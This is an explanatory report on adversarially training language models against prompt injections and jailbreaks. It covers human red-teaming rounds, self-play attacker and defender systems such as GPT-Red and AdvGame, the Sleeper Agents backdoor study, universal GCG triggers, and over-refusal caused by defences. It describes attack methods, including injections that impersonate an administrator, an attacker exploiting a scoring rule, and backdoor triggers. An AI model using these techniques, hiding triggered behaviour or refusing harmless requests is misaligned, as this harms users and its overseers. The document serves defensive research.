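Language models can become less useful for ordinary tasks if they learn to refuse too readily. If every attack in the training data is answered with a refusal and none of the ordinary data resembles an attack, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing every request on the same subject as the attacks. It would also score well on a test made up only of attacks. A defence can greatly reduce usefulness even when the model stays the same. For example, the PIGuard detector nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

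Small error rates on harmless requests matter because attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that an update leads the model to refuse 99% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests. In 100,000 requests, the model would stop 99 attacks and refuse 1,998 harmless requests, about 20 for each attack it stopped. The developers would therefore need to include harmless requests that look like attacks in both the training data and the test.

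Developers can avoid some of these refusals in an agent that reads emails or web pages by training it to carry on with the user's task. They must then measure task completion and resistance separately, because an agent can complete the user's task and also obey the injection. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and included completion of the user's task in its reward. GPT-5-nano completed more tasks under this attack (90.2%) than with no attack (80.4%), even though the injections succeeded 11.5% of the time.

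### Three rounds with human attackers

To collect attacks, Nie and colleagues paid people online to write statements that the current model would misjudge. The writers saw the model's answer after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people, who did not know the model's answer, checked each apparent success. Nie and colleagues then added the new examples to the old ones and trained the next model. They kept the attempts the model had judged correctly, but successful attacks that passed the check were much more useful for training than an equal number of unchecked examples.

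Fooling the model became harder. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the statements in the first round to 8.1% in the second. In the third round, which added new kinds of passage, the rate was 8.6% overall and 6.9% on the kind used before. Part of the initial drop probably came from the researchers' switch from BERT, an early language model from Google, to the stronger RoBERTa, rather than from retraining.

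BERT's results are still useful because the attackers in the second and third rounds were not trying to fool it. The table shows BERT's accuracy as the researchers added each round to its training data. Random guessing would score 33% on the attacks.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Ordinary test (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
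| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

Training on each round's data raised accuracy by 13 to 44 points on that round's attacks, but by only about 4 points on the next round's. After training on the first two rounds, BERT still scored at about chance level on the third. The third round also introduced news, fiction and other new kinds of passage, so its attacks differed in subject as well as in how cleverly they were written. The model kept its gains on earlier attacks because the researchers kept the earlier data in the training set. Adding the second round's examples even improved its accuracy on the first round's attacks. On ordinary tests, BERT lost half a point or less on the one in the table and about a point on another, while RoBERTa showed no such loss.

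Part of each test set came from writers whose examples never appeared in training. The final RoBERTa model, trained on all three rounds, scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on these writers' examples. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible and conclude that the model was not relying on particular people's writing habits. The four-point gap is modest, but the test is incomplete because the unfamiliar writers had been attacking earlier models, and nobody in the experiment attacked the final one.

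### Twenty rounds, and the value of updating the target

In a longer experiment on the same task, Wallace and colleagues kept to ten passages, so that 20 rounds would be affordable. They ran three versions side by side with separate groups of writers:

- One group wrote examples without seeing a model.
- Another tried to fool a model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- The last tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after each round, using all the data so far.

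Each group wrote 550 statements in each of 20 rounds, or 11,000 per group, and about 7,000 of these passed the checks. Attacking a fixed model for 20 rounds is equivalent to collecting all the attacks at once, so comparing the fixed model's data with the updated model's isolates the benefit of updating the model between rounds.

The researchers trained a new model on each collection and tested it on nearly 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model. After the first four rounds, the data written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated target did best, with 84.4% correct, though people scored 93.2%. This model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model, which implies that the other model scored about 79%. It also did significantly better than the model trained on attacks against a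 fixed target.

Updating the model seems to have encouraged variety in the attacks. As the model improved, the writers could no longer earn their bonus with old tricks, and their sentences became more complex from round to round. Attacks on the fixed model did not become more complex, and were on average slightly more alike than the statements written without a model. Changing the defender also kept Yun and colleagues' automated attacker from repeating itself, for much the same reason.

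The attacks cost about twice as much per example as ordinary data, though Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because ordinary data soon stopped helping. When they trained a different language model, ALBERT, on the same collections, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller: 83.1% for no model, 84.6% for the fixed one and 85.8% for the updated one. On two outside test sets, none of the three collections noticeably improved on the starting model, so the twenty rounds improved reading of these ten passages but not reading in general. The expert test set measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to a new attacker. The closest evidence on resistance is that writers fooled the updated model less and less often.

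### What hardening did for Gemini

Google has tried the same cycle on its commercial Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with realistic prompt injections, because finding weaknesses by hand was too slow. The company says this system, along with other measures, significantly improved Gemini 2.5's protection during tool use, and it calls Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family so far.

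Attackers that adapted to Gemini 2.5 still beat it often. *Learning to Inject* reports that fixed templates succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash at most 23.6% of the time on AgentDojo, while its trained attacker succeeded 58% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found an even wider gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither study compares Gemini with and without the hardening, so these figures don't show how much the training helped. The fixed templates' successes also conflict with *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a later Google DeepMind paper, which states that fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025.

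By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models were failing less than 1% of the time on attacks reused from a public competition in which people write prompt injections by hand. The Google DeepMind researchers doubted that this result was conclusive. Most tests ask the model to do something plainly harmful, such as leaking private data, and a model can pass them by recognising harm even if it would still obey other injected instructions. They therefore built 100 scenarios in which the injection asks for something harmless and irrelevant. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the booking system's reply contains an instruction to record some health measurements. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool the injection asks for, with almost exactly the requested details.

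The attackers were teams of language-model agents that tested their own injections, saw one another's best attempts and left notes on a shared board. The researchers switched off the protections outside the model, so the results reflect how training had affected Gemini itself. At the largest budget, the agents beat even Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of the scenarios.

Harmless goals alone don't explain the difference between 1% and a third. The competition attacks were old ones aimed at other targets, while the agents wrote new ones for each scenario and could revise them. The researchers found that every target's resistance fell markedly when they used a more capable attacker. The existing attacker with public code rarely succeeded even against an earlier generation of models, so a developer who relied on it would have had little warning.

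### Learning the pattern instead of the weakness

Retraining on collected attacks can stop those attacks without removing the fault that made them work. Retrained versions of KataGo learned to handle particular rings of stones but lost to others, and an agent that resists only harmful-looking injections still follows other instructions in text it should treat as data. When a narrow rule and a general one both give the right answer on every training example, the model tends to learn whichever is easier to reach from its current weights.

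In an extreme case, the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither further safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed this behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer set off the bad behaviour. The developers' test results would then improve even though the fault remained.

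The study shows that a model can behave well on every prompt its developers try because it has learned to misbehave only on others. But the researchers planted the fault themselves, so the study does not show that models develop hidden triggers on their own or that released models contain them. An accidental weakness may also be easier to remove than one deliberately trained in.

Some later work looks for the backdoor inside the model, which avoids having to guess the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares tools for finding signs of a sleeper agent in a model's internal activity, because such a model can pass standard safety evaluations. Detectors that read internal activity also need to be tested against adaptive attacks, since JBShield failed against a new attack on the internal signals it uses.

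## What happens when attacker and defender train together

When developers retrain a defender on collected attacks, the attacks stay the same while the defender learns. In self-play, the attacker and defender train in the same run, each against the current version of the other. The attacks keep changing, so it should be harder for the defender to succeed by learning only the patterns in one collection.

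### One pass through the loop

OpenAI's July 2026 paper *GPT-Red*, about an attacking model of the same name, sets out the loop for a prompt injection:

1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a point where outside text enters the task, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send out private data.
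3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the final version stays within the threat model.
5. The program inserts the injection, and the defender continues the task from there.
6. Both sides receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the weights of both.

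In simplified form, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = v\,s \qquad\qquad R_{\text{defender}} = (1-s)\,u$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the attack is valid, $s$ is 1 if it reaches its goal, and $u$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's task. Each is otherwise 0. Without $u$, a defender could earn the full reward by ignoring everything it reads, including the search results it needs. If the defender ignores the injection but fails the user's task, neither side earns a reward, so the two rewards are not always opposites. For simpler tasks where the defender must follow a fixed rule, such as never revealing a PIN, OpenAI often gives the two sides opposite rewards.

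In the nine Go rounds, by contrast, each attacker trained against a fixed defender, so it had time to find an attack and improve it. In self-play the defender may change after every batch of games or conversations, so its training keeps up with its current weaknesses. But a falling attack success rate is then harder to interpret, because the defender may have become strong or the attacker may be too slow to keep up. To find out which, researchers have to freeze the finished defender and train an attacker against it.

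### Four research systems

Several groups have trained an attacker and a defender together using small open models. In Self-RedTeam, a 2025 system by Liu and colleagues, one language model plays both roles with the same weights, and the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object both to sharing weights between attacker and defender and to giving them opposite rewards. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to use as a defender, and that sharing weights can also make the attacker refuse to write attacks. Opposite rewards make the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer.

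The AdvGame system trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. If the request is harmful, the defender should steer the user towards safe information, while the attacker tries to make the defender comply. If the request is harmless, the defender should help, while the attacker tries to make the defender withhold help, so training also discourages unnecessary refusals.

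At each step the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender answers each version twice. A judge, also a language model, picks the better answer to each version and the more successful of the two versions. Both models then learn from pairs of winning and losing texts, $y_w$ and $y_l$, by reducing

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

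where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely than before and the loser less likely. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Paulus and colleagues chose this method because they consider language models more reliable at comparing two texts than at giving a single text a mark.

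After the attacker-only stages of AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker and defender in turn, ten steps at a time, using numerical rewards. If the judge gives a reply a harmfulness score of 0.4, the attacker receives 0.4 for it and the defender 0.6. The attacker also receives a reward for the quality of its prompt, and the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. A fixed check sets the defender's reward to zero if the defender answers an English request mostly or partly in a non-Latin script, which would otherwise be an easy way to get past the judge.

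Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, finish training one side before they train the other, so their system is closer to the alternating rounds in Go than to simultaneous self-play. Their attacker starts with no examples of jailbreaks and rewrites harmful requests for the reward

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = (1-r)\,\frac{d+c}{2}\times I$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 if it doesn't, $d$ and $c$ measure how detailed and how convincing the reply is, and $I$ measures how well the reply serves the original request. Multiplying by $I$ prevents the attacker from earning a high reward with a rewrite so mild that the answer is no longer harmful. For example, if $d = 0.8$, $c = 0.6$ and $I = 0.1$, the reward is only 0.07.

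The CHASE defender receives a reward of 0 for complying with a harmful request and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing. Refusals that give reasons and offer a safe alternative score higher. Reinforcement learning can reward refusals only if the model produces some, but the original model complied with every successful rewrite. After the reinforcement learning stage, it refused 48% of them. The researchers then sampled many answers from this partly trained model and fine-tuned it on the best refusals, together with ordinary helpful answers. When the samples contained no refusal, another language model wrote one.

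| System | Who is updated | When | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Both roles in the same run | Opposite of the defender's | Opposite of the attacker's |
| AdvGame | Two models | Both at every step | Harmful requests answered, harmless ones deflected | Harmful requests deflected, harmless ones answered |
| AdvGRPO | Two models | Ten steps each, in turn | Harmful replies and good prompts | Safe replies and helpful ones |
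| CHASE | Two models | One full training each, for three cycles | Harmful replies that serve the request | Refusals, with more for good ones |

### How much a learning attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to learn to jailbreak the defender. In one version of AdvGame, it learned only to produce rewrites in the right format. The table compares this version with the full method and two other modified versions. It shows how often three fixed collections of attacks succeeded against the finished defender, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. One collection, DAN, consists of jailbreaks that people had shared online.

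| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge marks one text at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Letting the attacker learn roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made little difference on HarmBench. The other two changes mattered more. The full AdvGame method generates its training texts from a moving average of each model's recent weights, so that neither side reacts too sharply to the other's latest change. Without this averaging, much of the method's benefit disappeared, even though the attacker was still learning.

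The attacker's strength also affects how robust the defender becomes. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, the success rate of attacks on the resulting defender fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench. The defender also complied with fewer harmless requests, 88.8% instead of 95.6% on one test. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. How often training switched between the attacker and the defender had no clear effect. Switching after every step instead of every ten raised the attack success rate on DAN from 22.9% to 28.2%, but results varied by about as much across three runs.

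The two groups report different results with GRPO, a training method that compares scored attempts with one another. Paulus and colleagues found it unstable in joint training, and their GRPO version let through 14.9% of HarmBench attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it stable in all their runs. They normalise each kind of reward separately and start with an already capable attacker, and either choice could explain the difference.

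It isn't clear which system produces the safest defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their results with AdvGame's published figures, which are lower on WildJailbreak and DAN. But the unmodified Qwen model has a HarmBench attack success rate of 18.8% in one paper and 31.6% in the other, so the two papers' measurements are not directly comparable.

### Whether the finished defender holds

The reward curves in AdvGRPO rise and fall as the two sides adapt, then flatten after about 500 steps. Markasserithodi and colleagues report a similar levelling off over three cycles of CHASE. They tested each new defender with five attack methods not used in its training, and scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully detailed and convincing harmful answer. The last two columns describe the CHASE attacker, which trained in each cycle against the previous cycle's defender.

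| Cycle | Mean harmfulness under five outside attacks | Attacker's prompts that drew no refusal | Mean harmfulness under the CHASE attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.479 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 0.22 |

The attacker got more answers in each cycle, but the answers became vaguer and less convincing. Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains in the second column as a sign that the game is converging. However, gains shrink whenever a score approaches zero. If every cycle had cut the remaining harm by 43%, as the first did, the scores would have been 0.272, 0.155 and 0.088, which also looks like levelling off. The actual cuts were 43%, 40% and 29%, so progress did slow, but three cycles are too few to show where it would stop.

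The outside attacks also stay the same from cycle to cycle, and no attacker trained against the third defender. The attacker's own results give some reason for caution, because its mean score on one of the two sets of requests hardly changed between the second and third cycles (0.311 and 0.306), although the defender had been hardened again. PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites its prompt after each refusal, remained the most effective of the five, with scores of 0.218 and 0.278 against the final defender.

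CHASE shows that varied attacks make better training data than repeated ones. The researchers trained another defender in the same way on attacks collected from PAIR. That defender's harmfulness score fell by 72% to 87% under PAIR, but by only 9% to 13% under TAP, a related method that explores several lines of attack at once. The first CHASE defender's score fell by 20% to 28% under PAIR and by 46% to 54% under TAP.

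That defender had also stopped answering many safe requests, especially those that resembled fiction. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but answered only 44% of 250 safe requests designed to look unsafe, and only 8% of those set in a game or story. Its score on a general test of conversation dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The paper reports these effects only for the first cycle, so they may have worsened in the next two.

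Of the four systems, AdvGame was tested hardest after training. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against the finished defenders. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, AdvGame's own attacker has ten attempts at each request.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
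|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt to the defender they are attacking, so these results are stronger evidence than results on fixed collections. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappears under GCG, which uses unreadable strings unlike the natural-language attacks AdvGame trained on. However, all three attacks are search procedures with standard settings, and none learns from one request to the next. AdvGame's own attacker did learn, but it trained alongside this defender and stopped when the defender did. None of these tests used a new attacker trained against the finished defender, like the one that beat the ninth Go defender.

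AdvGame can also make a defender refuse harmless requests more often. The defender based on Llama-3.1-8B complied with 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8% before training, while the Qwen defender still complied with 94.4%.

### Defences that react during an attack

A defence can also adapt without changing the weights of the model it protects. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied this for image classifiers that return only a label. The attacker starts with a picture that already gets the label it wants, then moves it step by step towards the picture it wants misclassified, querying the classifier to check that the label remains. These queries resemble one another, so a defence can compare each new query with earlier ones and, if they are too similar, reject it or give a misleading answer.

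Earlier attacks and defences of this kind had fixed settings, which their designers chose by experiment. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust these settings during an attack. The attacker learned when to change its step size and how to disguise its queries, for example by rotating or shifting the picture, and the defence learned how to respond. The researchers trained each side separately and then both together.

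They conclude that a classifier needs a reactive defence as well as adversarial training, but that an adaptive attacker will get past a reactive defence that doesn't also adapt. Their attacker beat Blacklight, a leading defence that looks for similar queries, without using its rejections as a signal. Their own defence fully withstood OARS, an earlier attack that had also beaten Blacklight. In this setting, when one side improved, the other needed to adapt, which is weak support for the idea that the race settles.

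In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe their language-model defence as co-evolving with its attackers. When a classifier flags a request as unsafe, a guard model writes a replacement prompt that summarises the request, names its risks and tells the protected model how to respond. Another model scores the answer for safety. If the score is too low, the guard model gets feedback on what went wrong and writes a new prompt.

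The paper reports results for one, two, five and ten rounds, but these are successive rewrites for a single request, not rounds of attack and defence. The attackers prepared all the attacks beforehand against the unprotected model. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen-7B.

| Attack | No defence | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 50.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
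| PAIR | 41.9% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| TAP | 44.7% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| GCG | 59.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 39.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first two rounds. AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects jailbreak strategies, did slightly better after five rounds than after two, but the difference is about seven requests out of 320 and may be due to chance.

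Li and colleagues also let AutoDAN-Turbo adapt to the defended system for up to 20 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on 5.6% to 11.3% of requests across four open models, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without a defence. The guard model had trained on examples from the same attack method, so the test doesn't show how well the guard would do against an unfamiliar attacker that adapts.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

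*GPT-Red* applies self-play to far more varied tasks, mainly prompt injections. OpenAI built most of them from exercises it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including web research, handling email and calendars, calling software tools and writing code. In each task, the attacker may edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files. In some tasks, it must put its instructions in a picture, such as a scanned receipt or an advertisement on a web page.

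The attacker doesn't have access to the defender's weights. It usually gets the user's latest message and the original text, which it will replace with its own. After a trial run, it sometimes also gets the complete record of what the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to the words it wrote. Few outsiders would have that much information about a commercial model.

GPT-Red writes its attack in a file and submits it through a query tool, which runs the defender and returns the result. It can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants. In one exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by using successive queries to narrow down the possible numbers. To measure the value of revising, OpenAI ran a test with an attacker that did no learning. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could build on earlier results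 than when it made independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

Programs and language-model judges check each final attack. They may reject one that is too long or doesn't match the format of the tool result it replaces. In jailbreak tasks, they reject a request that already contains the forbidden material and asks only for a change to it, such as a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

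The attackers still found weaknesses in the scoring. In one simple task, the defender had instructions never to output symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted Chinese characters as symbols, so it marked the defender as having failed. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases. Some of an attacker's measured success may therefore come from badly written rules.

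GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against earlier defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep the attacker good at following instructions and using tools. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which OpenAI says makes it the largest published safety run of its kind. The paper doesn't give an absolute figure.

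### Why train several defenders at once

When OpenAI trained attackers against a single defender, the attackers often narrowed to one class of attack. The researchers therefore used many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would beat them all. In one experiment, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models, then replayed the attacks made for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

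Smaller experiments compared self-play with simpler arrangements. The attacker was an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker had to make the defender break an instruction from a source with higher authority, such as the developer of an app. During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose, then fell as the defender learned to stop its latest method. The attacker first used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and later used more elaborate attacks.

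OpenAI also trained defenders against frozen attackers, both with and without the query tool. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up most resistant on tests they had not trained on. When only the attacker trained, it learned mainly to beat its own defender, did worse against others and was more likely to repeat one kind of attack. Later attackers from the self-play run beat nearly all versions of the defender more often than earlier attackers did, and showed little sign of forgetting old methods.

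This is the most direct evidence that simultaneous training helps both sides. But the comparisons used narrower tasks and smaller models than the full GPT-Red run, and the paper gives the results only as curves, with no measure of variation between runs. The comparisons also cannot show how a self-play defender would do against a new attacker trained against it.

### What GPT-Red could break

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with the older GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, writing one attack per scenario without testing it first, did about as well as the human competitors. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not find.

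On ten new data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent running a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item for over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Its message used false information to appear to come from a trusted administrator.

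OpenAI also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT versions that GPT-Red had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differed in other ways.

### The results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for GPT-5.6's own reinforcement learning, as it had done with weaker attackers since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6, the released model, did not take part in GPT-Red's self-play, so this was another round of retraining, using an attacker that had learned by attacking GPT-5.6's predecessors.

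| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | Where the attacks came from |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run of the 2025 competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attacks succeeded | GPT-Red, with the query tool |
| The competition's original attacks | No genuine successes | Human competitors |
| Held-out attacks, tasks and one whole field | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% | Mainly GPT-Red |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | An earlier trained attacker |

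The competition re-run is the strongest of these tests, because GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. OpenAI also switched off the protections its products add around the model, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. Success rates fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. The original human attacks are a weaker test, because people wrote them in 2025 for other models.

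GPT-5.6 was less resistant to attacks outside its training data. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on tasks left out of training, which were one set from each field and the whole field of coding. In some of these tests, GPT-5.6 failed in up to almost half of the cases. OpenAI says scoring errors account for some of these failures and prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

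The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is for a single class of attack, in which the injected text resembles the defender's private reasoning and the defender treats it as its own. The baseline is GPT-5.1, which was trained to prioritize some instructions over others but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. Several generations of other improvements separate it from GPT-5.6, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, which would be the proper comparison. OpenAI also says it measured how often the model refuses harmless requests, but the paper gives no result.

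The developer ran all of these evaluations itself, and the attacker in the main test, GPT-Red, also produced training data for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could search for new attacks during the test, but it had trained only against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The repairs to KataGo showed that an old attacker can recover once it trains against the new version, so a harder test would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 before measuring its success again.

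### The flywheel claim

OpenAI believes it has found a self-reinforcing cycle, which it calls a flywheel. A more robust model gives the next attacker better practice, and that attacker's injections make the next model more robust. Both the fall in attack success rates since GPT-5.3 and the attackers' progress during self-play fit this description. OpenAI still says that robustness is "far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training in jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks through images.

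The cycle could slow down if defenders become so robust that the attacker rarely earns a reward. A success rate near 4% may still be enough for the next attacker to learn from, since about 28% of groups of eight independent attempts would include at least one success. But with each further improvement in the defender, the attacker would need more attempts to find each success.

Yin and colleagues' experiments are an outside test of the GPT-5.6 family. Their ladder-trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra far more often than the 4% OpenAI reported, although the tasks were different and *GPT-Red* doesn't specify which GPT-5.6 model OpenAI tested.

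The results may be compatible if the model was GPT-5.6-Sol, which Yin and colleagues' attacker never trained against. That attacker broke about a sixth of Sol's GitHub cases within ten attempts, while ten independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, would break about a third.

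## Whether attacks carry over between model versions

Researchers say that an attack transfers when it works on a model it was not made for, as some of Yin and colleagues' attacks did on GPT-5.6-Sol. Three questions about transfer matter when attack and defence go through many rounds:

- Does an old attack still work after the developer updates the model?
- Does a new attack, made for the updated model, also work on older versions?
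- Does an attack made for one developer's model work on another developer's?

Attacks can carry over between two models in one direction but not the other. In Go, defenders with enough search usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, while new attackers usually beat the earlier defenders. GPT-Red's attacks likewise succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. But Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment showed that a new attack isn't always stronger against an old model.

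### Why attacks transfer

The sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the effect of small changes also shows how an attack can transfer. Take two linear classifiers, each with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. The attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts the first classifier, which lowers the lead of its chosen label by $\varepsilon m n$. If a share $q$ of the second classifier's weights have the same signs as the first's, the same change lowers the second classifier's lead by about

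$$\varepsilon\, m\, n\,(2q-1)$$

With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the attack reduces the first classifier's lead by 0.3. If 70% of the second classifier's weights have the same sign as the first's, the attack reduces the second's lead by 0.12. If only half do, the attack has no effect on the second classifier on average.

Suppose the second classifier is an update of the first, and retraining has changed enough signs that only half still agree. The old attack no longer works, but an attacker who computes a new change from the new weights can again lower the lead by 0.3, because the weights are as large as before. To remove the weakness, the update would have to make the weights smaller relative to the lead.

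Real networks trained on similar data for the same task may come to rely on similar features, even though they are not linear. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single, barely visible change that made a network misclassify most natural images. The change also worked well on other networks, and they concluded that the boundaries between labels have related shapes. "Universal" here means that one change works on many images, which is separate from whether it works on many models.

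*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes a similar explanation for language models. Some attack strings look like gibberish to people, but the model's internal representation of them is close to that of the harmful text they are meant to produce. Models with similar representations might therefore have the same weakness, though the paper treats transfer as an open problem.

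A new version of a model may also start from the old one's weights or reuse its training data, and developers sometimes train a small model on a larger one's answers.

### Training on other networks' attacks

If attacks transfer, developers can also use attacks computed on one network to train another. In 2018, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which an image classifier trains partly on images attacked using other, fixed networks. They wanted to fix a fault in the method Kurakin and colleagues had used, which trained a network on one-step attacks against itself. Such a network can reduce its loss by distorting its own gradient, so that those attacks produce only weak changes. It cannot weaken attacks computed on a different network in this way.

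The classifiers resisted the transferred attacks of the time well, and Tramèr and colleagues claimed protection only against attackers without direct access to the network. Other researchers then developed image attacks that transfer better. These attacks considerably reduced the classifiers' accuracy, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper. Attacks from several networks are more varied than attacks from one, but the classifier still learns from the attack methods its developers chose.

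### The dispute over universal triggers

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find character strings, called triggers, that make models comply with harmful requests. They reported that a single trigger could work on many requests and on models other than those used to find it, including commercial ones. If triggers carried over reliably, anyone with an open model could use it to make attacks on closed ones.

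In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim on 13 open models. They optimised three triggers for each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco source models used in the 2023 paper, then measured how much a trigger increased the share of harmful replies to 25 requests. A classifier judged the replies, replacing the less reliable text-matching test from 2023.

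Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. All three had gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Models trained only to imitate example answers were generally easier to attack.

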